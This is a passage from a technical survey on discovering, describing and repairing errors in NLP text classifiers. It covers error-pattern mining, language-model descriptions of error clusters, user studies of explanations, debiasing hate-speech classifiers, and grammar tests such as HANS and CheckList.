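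### Searching for word patterns

In *Label-Descriptive Patterns and Their Application to Characterizing Classification Errors*, Hedderich, Fischer and colleagues (2021) search for combinations of words that separate errors from correct predictions. In their toy example, a system that answers questions about pictures gets both "How many ducks are in the picture?" and "How many roosters are in the puddle?" wrong. "Ducks" is also common in questions it gets right, but "how" and "many" occur together only in errors, which suggests the system has trouble with counting.

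Their method, PREMISE, chooses patterns by *minimum description length*. This principle favours the set of patterns $M$ that gives the shortest joint encoding of the patterns and the data $D$, measured in bits:

$$L(M)+L(D\mid M)$$

Imagine sending a message to someone who knows which predictions were wrong but not which words each review contains. Stating which 200 of the 1,000 reviews contain "but" takes $\log_2\binom{1000}{200}\approx 717$ bits. The sender can also list the errors and the correct predictions separately. If 50 of the errors contain "but", this takes

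$$\log_2\binom{100}{50}+\log_2\binom{900}{150}\approx 96+580\approx 677$$

bits, a saving of about 40. If only 20 errors contain it, the saving is about 3 bits. The sender must also transmit the pattern itself, which costs a little under 30 bits for one word from a vocabulary of 1,000. "But" is therefore worth including when it occurs in 50 errors and not when it occurs in 20. The cost also discourages near-duplicates, because once the set includes "how many", adding "how many elephants" costs more bits and saves very few.

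There are far too many combinations to test them all, so PREMISE starts with single words and repeatedly tries adding a word, pairing two words or merging two patterns. It discards candidates that fail Fisher's test at the 1% level, adds the one that saves the most bits, and stops when no candidate shortens the message further. A pattern can also include alternatives, such as "what" with exactly one of "color", "colors" and "colour". PREMISE finds these alternatives using word vectors that place similar words close together.

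Hedderich and colleagues first tested PREMISE on artificial data containing patterns they had planted. It recovered them almost perfectly in most settings, whereas several older methods returned thousands of patterns when only a few existed. They then examined Visual7W, a system that answered 54% of multiple-choice questions about pictures correctly. The patterns in its errors involved counting, colours, positions and reading signs. A newer system, LXMERT, also had trouble with counting, but PREMISE found no patterns about colour or position. Some patterns marked questions that were too easy. For example, the answer to "who took the photo" was nearly always "photographer", so a system could get it right without using the picture.

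Hedderich and colleagues tested whether the patterns could help repair a network that marks names in text. Its F1 score was 0.93 on the kind of data it had learned from but 0.61 on a more varied collection. PREMISE found 190 patterns in the errors, and several reflected differences between the two collections. "Wall Street" appeared because the two were labelled by different rules, and "God", "Jesus" and "Samuel" came from Bible passages that nobody had labelled. The researchers took the top 50 patterns, drew five training sentences for each and fine-tuned the network on them. This raised the F1 score to 0.67, compared with 0.62 after fine-tuning on randomly chosen sentences. Some of this gain may come from learning the new collection's labelling rules. Neither experiment involved labelling whole texts, but PREMISE needs only the words and a record of which predictions were wrong, so it can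 also be used on a text classifier.

PREMISE ignores word order and cannot express a pattern such as "the second sentence is very short". Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, have a language model write each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. They are looking for shortcuts, so they test whether a pattern is associated with a label in the training data rather than with errors. To guard against coincidences, they correct for the number of tests and require each pattern to pass again on held-out texts.

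On MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs with the same three labels as e-SNLI, this produced ten patterns, including heavy word overlap, which is associated with "follows", and negation in the second sentence, which is associated with "contradicts". Ravuru and Srivastava then had a second language model remove the patterns without changing the relation between the sentences. The edits showed that BERT relied on nine of the patterns and RoBERTa on six. One pattern multiplied the odds of a contradiction by ten in the data, yet neither classifier relied on it, so a strong association in the data doesn't prove that a classifier uses the pattern. The edits often removed several patterns at once, so the results probably overstate the effect of some patterns.

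Ravuru and Srivastava repaired the classifiers by rebalancing the existing training data. On HANS, a test in which word overlap is misleading, BERT's accuracy rose from 52.4% to 65.0% and RoBERTa's from 74.5% to 78.6%. They also used a different rebalancing method to repair a BERT classifier for toxic comments. Accuracy for the group it handled worst rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, while average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. When they used single-word patterns that passed the same statistical tests, the worst group's accuracy rose only to 68.2%.

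### Predicting errors from linguistic features

Testing patterns one at a time can mislead when two features occur together. Suppose that 160 of the 200 reviews with "but" are long, compared with 40 of the 800 without it. Suppose also that the classifier gets 30% of long reviews and 5% of short ones wrong, whether or not they contain "but". It then makes 48 + 2 = 50 errors on reviews with "but" and 12 + 38 = 50 on reviews without it. The error rates are 25% and 6.25%, as before, but length explains the whole difference.

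One solution is to train a second, readable model to predict the first model's errors from several features at once. In a logistic regression, for example, the probability of an error is

$$p(\text{error}\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_0+\sum_k w_k h_k(x))}}$$

where each $h_k(x)$ is a linguistic feature of the text $x$, such as its length or whether it contains "but". Each weight $w_k$ gives the effect of one feature with the others held constant. With "but" as the only feature, its weight is $\ln 5\approx 1.6$, because the odds of an error are 50 to 150 with the word and 50 to 750 without it. If the model also includes length, the weight of "but" drops to zero.

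Misra, Liu and Mahmud (2021), in *Accountable Error Characterization*, predict errors from features that people can understand. On the Stanford film-review sentences, their method sorted a sentiment classifier's errors into readable categories. It also gave promising results in finding texts the classifier would get wrong, compared with choosing those it was least certain about. They suggest using such texts in the next round of training, though this isn't guaranteed to repair the classifier.

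Some tools make the comparison without a second model. *Azimuth* (Gauthier-Melançon, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2022) is an open-source program that tags each text by fixed rules. Some tags use parse trees and parts of speech to mark texts that lack a subject, a verb or an object. Others mark very short texts, texts whose nearest neighbours have a different label, and texts whose predicted label changes after an edit that should not affect it. Azimuth reports the classifier's performance for each tag, so a developer can see whether texts without a verb are misclassified more often than the rest. It also breaks performance down by label and shows which words had the highest attributions in wrong predictions, which can point to weaknesses that no tag covers.

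A language model can suggest features that nobody listed in advance. In *Representing and Clustering Errors in Offensive Language Detection*, Otey, Biester and Wilson (2025) tried this on 196 errors by an English classifier and 106 by a classifier for Levantine Arabic. They showed a language model each text and asked which linguistic features might have caused the error. For one English post, the model listed a misspelling, the abbreviation "wtf", the question form and an ellipsis. They turned these lists into vectors and grouped similar ones using k-means clustering. For comparison, they also clustered the classifier's CLS vectors, sentence vectors from a separate encoder, and a combination of the sentence vectors and the feature lists.

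Annotators tested whether the clusters made sense to people by trying to pick out the intruder among five texts, four from one cluster and one from another. Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

| What they clustered | English | Levantine Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier's CLS vectors | 27.8% | 15.8% |
| Sentence vectors | 67.6% | 12.5% |
| Linguistic features written by a language model | 34.3% | 31.6% |
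| Sentence vectors and linguistic features | 67.6% | 17.6% |

For English, the linguistic features added nothing to the sentence vectors, which mostly grouped posts by the people they targeted. The CLS vectors mainly separated the errors by predicted label, which a confusion matrix already shows. The features did best for Arabic, but their 31.6% was only six correct answers out of 19, so the advantage could easily be due to chance.

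Otey and colleagues clustered only errors, so the base-rate problem remains. A cluster of misclassified posts about religion doesn't show that religion is a weakness, because the classifier may label hundreds of other posts about religion correctly. The features are also guesses, because the researchers told the language model that each post was misclassified and asked it for reasons. They didn't check whether correcting the spelling would have changed the label.

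### Clusters that a language model describes

Another approach is to cluster texts by meaning, find the clusters with many errors and have a language model describe what their texts share. *SEAL* (2022) does this with GPT-3, splitting large groups of errors until each has fewer than 25 texts. A description based only on a cluster's own texts may be too general. In a news dataset, for example, "news articles" fits every cluster. *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (2022) instead describes how one cluster differs from all the others.

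Menon and Srivastava check the description as well. Their method, DISCERN, works as follows:

1. Cluster the validation texts, both right and wrong predictions, and keep the clusters with an above-average error rate.
2. Have one language model describe what the texts in a cluster share.
3. Have a second language model judge whether the description fits each text inside and outside the cluster.
4. Return these judgements to the first model, which revises the description until it fits more than 80% of the texts inside and fewer than 20% of those outside, or until it has made five attempts.

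For a cluster of news stories about internet laws and regulators, the final description was that legal and regulatory issues in technology "are debated in various news articles". Menon and Srivastava then had a language model write new training examples to fit the descriptions. The table shows the accuracy of DistilBERT before and after training on 1,000 of these examples. TREC contains questions labelled by type, AG News contains news stories labelled by topic, and Covid contains tweets labelled by sentiment.

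| How the language model wrote the new examples | TREC | AG News | Covid |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new examples | 58.5% | 75.8% | 47.7% |
| From sample texts in the cluster, without a description | 78.0% | 80.7% | 48.1% |
| From keywords | 75.7% | 80.8% | 49.3% |
| From the first description | 79.0% | 81.0% | 48.6% |
| From the revised description | 79.2% | 83.4% | 49.1% |

Most of the improvement came from having more data. The classifiers were trained on only 1,500 to 4,000 texts, so almost any relevant examples would help. The revised description added 2.7 points over using sample texts alone on AG News, but only about one point on the other two datasets. Keywords did slightly better than descriptions on the Covid tweets. Menon and Srivastava also measured accuracy on the same validation texts they had used to find the clusters, so the figures may overstate the gain on new texts.

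When GPT-4 replaced GPT-3.5 as the describer, accuracy on AG News rose to 86.9% with revised descriptions and 86.4% with first drafts. On TREC, the first drafts did better, so revision may matter less with stronger models. Menon and Srivastava also used descriptions to choose real, unlabelled texts for people to label. This usually worked less well than choosing the texts the classifier was least confident about, especially when they added only a few texts.

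It is unclear whether a language model would group errors as a person does. *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (2025) compares groupings of errors in generated text using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for unrelated ones. GPT-4o scored 0.63 to 0.73 on artificial data but only about 0.15 on real errors, where conventional clustering scored no more than 0.05. Although the task was not classification, the difference suggests that success on artificial errors is weak evidence of success on real ones.

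In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) group texts into slices with a small amount of human help. A person labels whether a few texts belong to a slice, and a small classifier learns to recognise the rest from a language model's internal vectors. The person then labels the texts the classifier is least certain about. They tested this on toxic-comment data, using vectors from Llama 3.1 and features from a sparse autoencoder. A few hundred labels were enough for slices about women or Christians, which have characteristic words. Slices based on readers' reactions were harder, and some hardly improved with fewer than 1,000 labels.

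For the reaction "disagree", the best classifier correctly judged whether a text belonged to the slice 85.8% of the time after 250 answers, 2% of those available. This figure is hard to judge without knowing what share of the texts belonged to the slice. If it was a fifth, always answering "no" would be right 80% of the time. The experiment tested whether the method could recognise groups already labelled in the dataset, so it doesn't show whether the method can discover unknown ones. Zhang and colleagues didn't test repair.

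### Linguistic rules or free text?

A linguistic rule, such as "contains a negation" or "has no verb", gives the same result every time and can be applied to a million texts with very little computation. But people tend to write the rules that are easy to program. In *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024) looked at 20 popular projects on a platform for sharing model evaluations. Almost all the criteria for dividing up texts came from existing labels or simple calculations, such as text length. Many suspected weaknesses involve groups of texts that are harder to identify with a program, such as "sentence pairs that depend on knowledge of the world".

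Rules also miss texts that express the same idea in different words. When Yang and colleagues searched hotel reviews for the word "location", they found only 6% of the reviews about a hotel's location. A longer search expression, which they wrote after reading 30% of the correct examples, found 65%. Their method, SemSlicer, turns a plain-language description into a yes-or-no question and has a language model answer it for every text. Its most accurate automatic version had an F1 score of 83% in identifying the reviews about location.

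But the result can depend heavily on the wording of the question. For comments about immigrants, the F1 score was 22% with one automatically revised question and 95% with one that a person had edited. A developer who uses a free-text description therefore has to check which texts the language model accepts. A rule is easier to check, but it can only describe features that a program can calculate. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that their executable patterns cannot capture shortcuts based on topic or style.

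### What happens when one collects every matching text?

The main criticism of automatic discovery is that a classifier may look weak on a slice only because the method selected examples it got wrong. Suppose again that the classifier mislabels 20 of the 200 reviews with "but", so the word makes no difference to the error rate. A method that looks for groups with many errors might return 25 of these reviews, 15 of them mislabeled. The group has an error rate of 60%, and "reviews with a contrast" accurately describes every review in it. But the error rate for all reviews that fit this description is still 10%.

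Johnson and colleagues found that people's descriptions of image groups often fail to identify where a model performs poorly. People described groups that two discovery algorithms had selected, and the researchers then tested the model on up to 40 images that matched each description. They counted a description as correct if accuracy on those images was at least 20 points below normal. For one algorithm, 73% of descriptions were correct, and for the other, 49%, compared with 35% when people saw a random selection of errors. Descriptions that matched at least 15 of the 20 images in a group were no more likely to be correct (60%) than descriptions overall (61%).

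DISCERN's check on texts outside the cluster only partly answers this criticism. Suppose a cluster has 50 of 1,500 texts and an error rate of 60%, while the rate elsewhere is 10%. A description can pass the check if it fits 41 texts inside the cluster and 279 outside it. If errors are evenly spread within each group, the error rate for all 320 matching texts is only about 16%, against 12% for the whole dataset. Most of the texts that fit the description would then be ones the classifier handles normally.

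A stronger reply is to collect every matching text and recalculate the gap. PREMISE does this as it searches, by counting each pattern in all errors and all correct predictions. For free-text descriptions, Yang and colleagues recommend treating a discovered slice as a hypothesis and using SemSlicer to gather the complete set. They tested SemSlicer on 26 known groups of texts, seven of which had significantly lower accuracy than their dataset as a whole. SemSlicer identified all seven, with one false alarm, although its average F1 score for selecting the right texts was only 72%.

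Such imperfect collections can still reveal a weakness because wrongly included texts usually shrink the gap in error rates without removing it. If 70% of the collected texts belong to a slice with a 25% error rate, and the others have a 6.25% error rate, the measured rate is 0.7 × 25% + 0.3 × 6.25% ≈ 19%. The 26 groups were ready-made topics, such as religions and types of product, so the test doesn't show how many slices from a method like DISCERN would remain weak after the same check. Yang and colleagues estimated that checking one description against 6,000 comments would cost about $1.70, compared with $432 for human annotators.

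## Do explanations help people find and fix errors?

A description such as "comments about immigrants" identifies where a classifier fails, but someone still has to find out why and change the model. People use explanations to predict a classifier's output, notice when an output is wrong, and correct the model.

Predicting a classifier's output, noticing its errors and correcting them require different knowledge. Suppose a hate speech classifier reacts to the word "gay". Anyone who knows this can predict that it will flag "my gay neighbour baked us a cake". Anyone who understands the comment can see that the flag is wrong, even if they know nothing about the classifier. But people recognise fake hotel reviews only about 60% of the time, according to figures in *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021), so even someone who could predict every label wouldn't know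 which ones were wrong. Correcting the classifier is harder still, because the change has to remove the fault without damaging the rest of its behaviour. Deleting "gay" from every text would stop the false alarm, but it would also hide whom a real insult is aimed at.

### Predicting the label

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. In one version of the test, the students studied 16 film reviews with the classifier's labels and predicted its labels for new reviews. They then studied the same 16 reviews with explanations and predicted again. Half of the classifier's labels for the new reviews were wrong, so a student who gave every new review its correct label would score 50%. In the other version, the students predicted how the classifier would label a review after a program had changed some of its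 words.

The students predicted 62.7% of the labels correctly without explanations. LIME raised their accuracy by 1.0 percentage point, and a combination of four methods raised it by 3.8. The margins of error were about ten points, so the study found no clear benefit but could have missed a useful one. For a model that predicted income from personal records, LIME raised the students' accuracy by 11.3 points. The text classifier was an LSTM, not a transformer.

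One of their examples shows how an explanation can fail. The classifier labelled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive, but it labelled an altered version, "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", negative. LIME had given each of its five chosen words in the original a weight below 0.04, so the explanation gave no sign that changing three of them would reverse the label. Hase and Bansal also found no evidence that explanations the students rated higher led to better predictions.

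Arora and colleagues repeated the test with BERT and a logistic regression on fake hotel reviews, and added a second task in which participants edited each review to lower the classifier's confidence without changing what the guest had experienced. Participants saw explanations for 20 practice reviews but not for the 10 test reviews. No explanation clearly helped them predict either classifier's labels. But people who had seen the logistic regression's word weights lowered its confidence by 8.9 points in the test, compared with 5.9 for those who had not. For BERT, LIME and integrated gradients didn't help with editing, but a list of cue words from a linear model trained to imitate BERT did, perhaps because a general list is easier to apply to a new review than highlights from earlier ones.

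Many researchers now use language models in place of human participants, which is much cheaper. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, show why this can mislead. On several datasets, language models that saw only the task and the names of the labels matched over 70% of a classifier's outputs. Half of the classifier's outputs were wrong, so matching 70% of them means repeating at least 40% of its mistakes. Adding explanations in the form of attributions, concepts or written reasons improved the match only a little. When the researchers replaced the label names with codes, the most helpful "explanation" was the real name of the predicted label, which contains no information about how the classifier works.

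Highlighting a sentence may help more than highlighting a word. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, had GPT-5-mini predict how three smaller models would answer questions about a passage. Naming the sentence that had most influenced an earlier answer raised exact matches by 10 to 17 points, whereas naming the most influential word changed them by about one point at most. Step-by-step reasoning from Llama helped even more, by 24.0 points. But the same reasoning also made predictions about the other models more accurate, by an average of 18.2 points, so it probably helped mostly by giving information about the passage rather than about Llama.

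### Noticing that a label is wrong

Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020), in *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, asked 480 people to estimate how many readers would call a comment toxic, choosing one of four ranges. The researchers deliberately included many comments that their classifier, a recurrent network, had misclassified. People were right 54.4% of the time without help, 52.5% with the classifier's prediction, and 52.4% with the prediction and highlighted words. With 80 people in each condition, the study had a good chance of detecting a difference of five points.

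The highlights did reduce the average time per comment, from 11.9 to 10.0 seconds. They also changed the kind of mistake people made. When people saw highlights without a prediction, they underestimated toxicity in 35.3% of answers, up from 27.6%, and overestimated it in 13.3%, down from 17.9%. The network highlights little or nothing in comments it considers harmless, so people may have read unmarked text as safe.

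Some earlier studies reported that people make better decisions with explanations, but in those studies the classifier was much more accurate than the people. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment on fake reviews in which people alone were right 51.1% of the time, people with the classifier 74.6% and the classifier alone 87.0%. The participants would have done better by accepting every label from the classifier. In such a setting, an explanation can improve results just by making people accept the classifier's labels more often.

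Bansal and colleagues therefore chose reviews on which RoBERTa was about as accurate as people, with around 100 participants in each condition. On beer reviews, the classifier was right 84% of the time and people alone 82%. People who saw its label and confidence reached 89%, better than either alone. People who also saw LIME highlights reached 88%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The average changed little because highlights made people more accurate when the classifier was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On book reviews, however, highlights improved accuracy by 5% when the classifier was wrong. Most people could spot those errors unaided, which may have led them to distrust the classifier.

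Written explanations may be more persuasive than highlights. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, written reasoning made people significantly more likely to accept wrong suggestions (partial eta squared 0.086, a moderate effect), while highlighting had no measurable effect. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) looked at cases where an AI disagreed with a person's first choice. When the AI was wrong and gave a text explanation, people without AI experience switched to its answer 73.3% of the time, compared with 36.9% for people with experience.

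Explanations can also raise confidence without improving decisions. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people's accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer. After they read an explanation, accuracy was 48.8%, but average confidence had risen from 3.61 to 3.81. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), neutral explanations made people follow predictions about census and student data more often, but the effect was small (partial eta squared = 0.03), and extremely persuasive explanations seemed to work less well. These figures don't show how strongly an explanation would sway a content moderator.

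*BiasX* (2023) gave content moderators short texts stating the stereotype that a post implied. In a study with over 450 participants, these texts helped moderators recognise subtly toxic posts. *BiasX* also compared texts written by experts with texts generated by GPT-3.5. A text that missed the implied stereotype could make moderators' decisions worse. These texts explain the post rather than how a classifier labelled it, so they wouldn't help a developer fix the classifier.

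### Repairing a classifier that reacts to group names

In *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT on 24,353 posts from the social network Gab, 2,027 of them labelled as hate speech. The classifier flagged both a racist post and a *New York Times* sentence about ethnic hatred among Africans. Both contained the word "black".

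To find out how general the problem was, they first trained a logistic regression on word counts and picked 25 group-related words from its largest weights, including "muslim", "gay" and "black". They then scored BERT's words with a method called sampling and occlusion. Let $s(x)$ be the classifier's score for "hate" minus its score for "not hate", before softmax. The importance of a word $w$ is

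$$\phi(w)=\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\bigl[s(x_\delta)-s(x_\delta\setminus w)\bigr]$$

where $x_\delta$ is a copy of the text in which a language model has replaced the neighbours of $w$, and $x_\delta\setminus w$ is the same copy with $w$ masked. Averaging over many possible neighbours separates the effect of the word from that of its particular context. When Kennedy and colleagues averaged these scores over the test posts, "jews", "islam", "mexican" and "muslim" were among the 20 most important words, alongside slurs.

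The repair adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss $\mathcal{L}'$ for every listed word in a text:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}'+\alpha\sum_{w\in x\cap S}\phi(w)^2$$

Here $S$ is the list of 25 words and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose "black" raises the hate score by 1.0 with one set of neighbours and by 0.6 with another. Its importance is the average, 0.8, and with $\alpha=0.1$ the penalty is 0.1 × 0.8² = 0.064. If training reduces the importance to 0.2, the penalty drops to 0.004. Because the penalty applies to the word's average effect, the classifier can still learn that "black" is part of an insult when it appears with particular words.

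To measure false alarms on new text, the researchers collected 12,500 *New York Times* articles that contained the listed words. They assumed none was hate speech, so they counted every flag as a false alarm. The table gives averages over ten training runs.

| Training method | F1 on Gab | Share of hate speech found | False alarms on news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 67.9 | 66.8% | 22.2% |
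| Listed words deleted from all texts | 63.4 | 60.1% | 10.2% |
| Penalty, $\alpha=0.1$ | 69.5 | 69.0% | 16.8% |
| Penalty, $\alpha=1$ | 66.7 | 69.4% | 9.9% |

The stronger penalty more than halved the false alarms and lowered F1 by about one point, which is within the variation between runs. Deleting the words reduced false alarms just as much but made the classifier miss more hate speech. After training with the penalty, "muslim" fell 1,855 places in the ranking of important words, and words such as "poisoned" and "blamed" rose. Each round of training took almost four times as long.

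An independent replication, *Reproducibility Report* (Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick, 2021), supports part of this result. On the Gab version, the weaker penalty cut false alarms from 29.5% to 25.4% and raised F1 from 60.1 to 64.2, though both changes were small compared with the variation between runs. With a classifier trained on posts from the white supremacist forum Stormfront, the original study reduced false alarms from 7.7% to 4.6%, but the replication found no improvement (8.1% without the penalty and 9.1% with it).

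### Is a list of group names linguistic knowledge?

The list is a lexicon of words chosen by people, so it counts as linguistic knowledge, though of a very simple kind. It contains no information about meaning or grammar, so the penalty on "black" applies whether the word describes a person or a coat, and the penalty on "race" applies whether it refers to ethnicity or a marathon. The list also reflects the training data. It includes "women" but not "men", and "africans" but not "asians" or "refugees". Because the news articles all contained listed words, the test can't show whether false alarms also fell for groups missing from the list.

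The scores revealed faults that a list of groups would not cover. "Nitrous" and "niro" were also among BERT's 20 most important words, perhaps because they share a fragment with a slur. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) used SHAP on a toxicity classifier and found that single swear words or political terms sometimes caused false alarms.

Above all, a list can identify words the classifier should not rely on, but not what makes a sentence about a group hateful. Kennedy and colleagues mention a post defending an insult to Haiti, El Salvador and Africa, which a reader can recognise as offensive only by connecting two sentences and knowing the background. The wider problem has continued since BERT. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) reports that commercial moderation services block both too much and too little when moderating hate speech against groups.

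### Switching off faulty features

Kennedy and colleagues knew what they were looking for. Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020), in *FIND*, let people search for faults without a prepared list. Their classifiers were convolutional networks, which detect short word sequences, and each had only 30 features before the output layer. A word cloud showed which sequences activated a feature most strongly, and ten crowd workers judged which label, if any, it should support. If the majority disagreed with the network's weights, the system switched the feature off:

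$$p=\text{softmax}\bigl((W\odot Q)f+b\bigr)$$

Here $f$ holds the 30 feature values, $W$ and $b$ are the output layer's parameters, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. Every entry of $Q$ starts at one, and setting a column to zero disables the corresponding feature. The researchers then retrained the output layer.

In one experiment, the classifier separated messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, the task on which LIME had revealed "Posting" as a shortcut. Workers disabled about 14 features, many of which detected people's names. Afterwards, the F1 score fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on similar messages but rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on web pages about religion. In another experiment, the classifier decided whether a biography described a surgeon or a nurse. A measure of how much false-positive rates differed by gender fell from 0.250 to 0.163, and the equivalent measure for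 false negatives fell from 0.338 to 0.149.

The same procedure increased gender bias in a classifier of abusive language. Workers approved features that detected phrases such as "these girls are terrible" because the phrases are abusive. One annotator then disabled every feature involving gender, 18 of the 30 on average. This reduced bias on most measures but lowered the F1 score on the original data by 4%. The features people removed therefore depended on their instructions as well as on the word clouds.

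Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues acknowledge that BERT's 768 features would take far more work to inspect, and that a single feature may detect both useful and harmful patterns. Newer tools still require judgement. In *Diagnosing Failure Patterns in Large Language Models*, Beekman (2026) observed eight practitioners using a toolkit of explanation methods. The practitioners often didn't know what a result meant or what to do about it, and they made progress mainly by comparing runs and testing their own hypotheses.

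### What the classifier never learned

Attribution scores reflect only the evidence the classifier used. If a classifier never learned the idiom "damp squib", then "damp" and "squib" may both score near zero in "the film was a damp squib", and so may "the". The scores don't show that ignoring "the" is harmless while missing the idiom explains the error.

In *XCrowd*, Smirnova, Yang and Cudre-Mauroux (2024) asked crowd workers which words a model should use to classify the relation between two names in a sentence, such as whether two people are siblings, and compared these words with the model's attributions. A word that people marked but the model did not use suggests missing knowledge, and a word that only the model used suggests a shortcut. A second program used patterns in these comparisons to detect 98% of a BERT-based model's errors and 82% of an LSTM's. These figures don't measure how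 many correct predictions it also flagged.

The comparison also depends on what people can express by marking words. For example, someone can't express the "A but B" rule by highlighting "but" in a film review.

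## Does the classifier know grammar, and does it use it?

Besides examining word scores, researchers can test whether a classifier follows a rule such as "A but B" by giving it sentences whose correct labels depend on grammar, or by looking for grammatical information in its internal vectors. These two methods can give different results for the same model, because its vectors may contain information that doesn't affect the label.

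### Sentence pairs that share the same words

Grammar is easiest to test when the vocabulary gives nothing away. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built such a test for classifiers that decide whether one sentence follows from another. They suspected that classifiers trained on MNLI answer "follows" whenever the second sentence reuses the words of the first. They described three shortcuts of this kind, each a special case of the one before:

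- *Lexical overlap*: a sentence follows if all its words occur in the first sentence, in any order.
- *Subsequence*: a sentence follows if it is an unbroken stretch of the first sentence.
- *Constituent*: a sentence follows if it is a complete branch of the first sentence's parse tree.

Their test set, HANS, contains 30,000 pairs made from 30 templates. In half of the pairs, the second sentence follows from the first, as the shortcuts predict. For each shortcut, the table gives an example where the second sentence doesn't follow, along with the accuracy of a BERT classifier that was right on 84% of ordinary MNLI pairs. HANS counts both "contradicts" and "neither" as "does not follow", so guessing would score 50%.

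| Shortcut | First sentence | Second sentence, which does not follow | BERT, pairs that follow | BERT, pairs that don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. | 98% | 16% |

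BERT's overall accuracy is close to 50% because it gave nearly every pair the same answer, as the separate figures show. Min, Yang and Wein (2025) trained BERT again in *When Does Meaning Backfire?* and found that it answered "follows" for 94.7% of HANS. Crowd workers did about equally well on both kinds of pair. They were right on 75% of the pairs where the second sentence follows from the first and 77% of those where it doesn't. Three linguists averaged 97% overall.

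The training data largely explains the shortcuts. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 MNLI training pairs that support the lexical-overlap shortcut and only 261 that contradict it. In 133 of those 261, the first sentence contains a negation that the second lacks, so a classifier could handle them by treating negation as a sign of contradiction. Other networks trained on MNLI did no better. One that received the parse tree of each sentence as part of its input scored 2%, 6% and 11% on pairs where the second sentence doesn't follow from the first.

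BERT got every subject-object swap wrong. For example, it inferred "The lawyer called the judge" from "The judge called the lawyer". Yet Yoav Goldberg had shown that the same pre-trained model usually prefers verb forms that agree with the subject, which requires telling subjects from other nouns. McCoy and colleagues concluded that BERT most likely had this information and that it had not learned from MNLI how the information bears on inference.

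Retraining supports this view. BERT scored about 100% on all six groups after its training data was expanded with 30,000 pairs built like those in HANS. It still got all the swaps right when the added pairs included no swaps, so it had learned something more general than a list of templates.

Passive sentences showed the limits of this repair. When the added passive pairs all had a second sentence that doesn't follow from the first, BERT misclassified every passive pair where it does follow. When the second sentence always followed, BERT misclassified every passive pair where it doesn't. It had apparently learned to give all passives the same answer instead of working out who did what. On misleading pairs from another dataset, which uses comparisons such as "the cat is not more nasty than the dog", the extra training raised accuracy from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to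 33% for long ones.

The problem persists in BERT but is smaller in larger models. In 2026 Ravuru and Srivastava found that BERT averaged 9.5% accuracy on lexical-overlap pairs where the second sentence doesn't follow from the first. Training it to discount the shortcuts they had found raised this to 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 19 points between runs. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B, when prompted, scored 98.9% on pairs where the second sentence follows and 42.3% on pairs where it doesn't. Min and colleagues report 82% overall for GPT-4o. Much stronger models have appeared since, so these scores probably understate what current models can do.

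Ordinary test scores are still weak evidence that a model analyses grammar, even for newer models. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) tested language models on MNLI pairs after deleting the nouns or the verbs. Without verbs, "The doctor paid the actor" becomes "The doctor the actor", and a reader can't tell what happened. The table shows how much of each model's advantage over guessing remained after these deletions.

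| Model | MNLI accuracy, intact pairs | Advantage kept without nouns | Advantage kept without verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 56% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 49% | 64% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7% | 36% | 50% |

The models may have used clues in the remaining words or memorized pairs from a dataset that has been public for years. Either would let them answer many of the questions without information about who did what to whom.

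### Short sentences with obvious answers

HANS tests one task and one family of shortcuts, while CheckList is a general method for writing such tests. Marco Tulio Ribeiro, one of the inventors of LIME, presented CheckList with Tongshuang Wu and others in *Beyond Accuracy: Behavioral Testing of NLP Models with CheckList* (2020). For each ability on a list, such as handling negation, names or typing errors, the user writes up to three kinds of test.

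- A *minimum functionality test* is a set of short sentences with obvious labels. A template such as "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}" produces hundreds of them, including "I didn't love the food".
- An *invariance test* makes a change that should not matter, such as replacing one place name with another. For sentiment, the classifier fails if its label changes and the probability moves by more than 0.1.
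- A *directional expectation test* makes a change that should push the prediction a known way. After someone adds "You are lame." to a tweet, the sentiment score should not rise by more than 0.1.

The last two kinds compare the classifier's predictions with each other, so they work on unlabelled texts. The table gives failure rates for three commercial sentiment services in late 2019 and for BERT and RoBERTa fine-tuned on SST-2.

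| Kind of test | Example | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | "The food is not poor." | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% | 13.2% | 2.6% |
| Minimum functionality | "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% | 7.2% |
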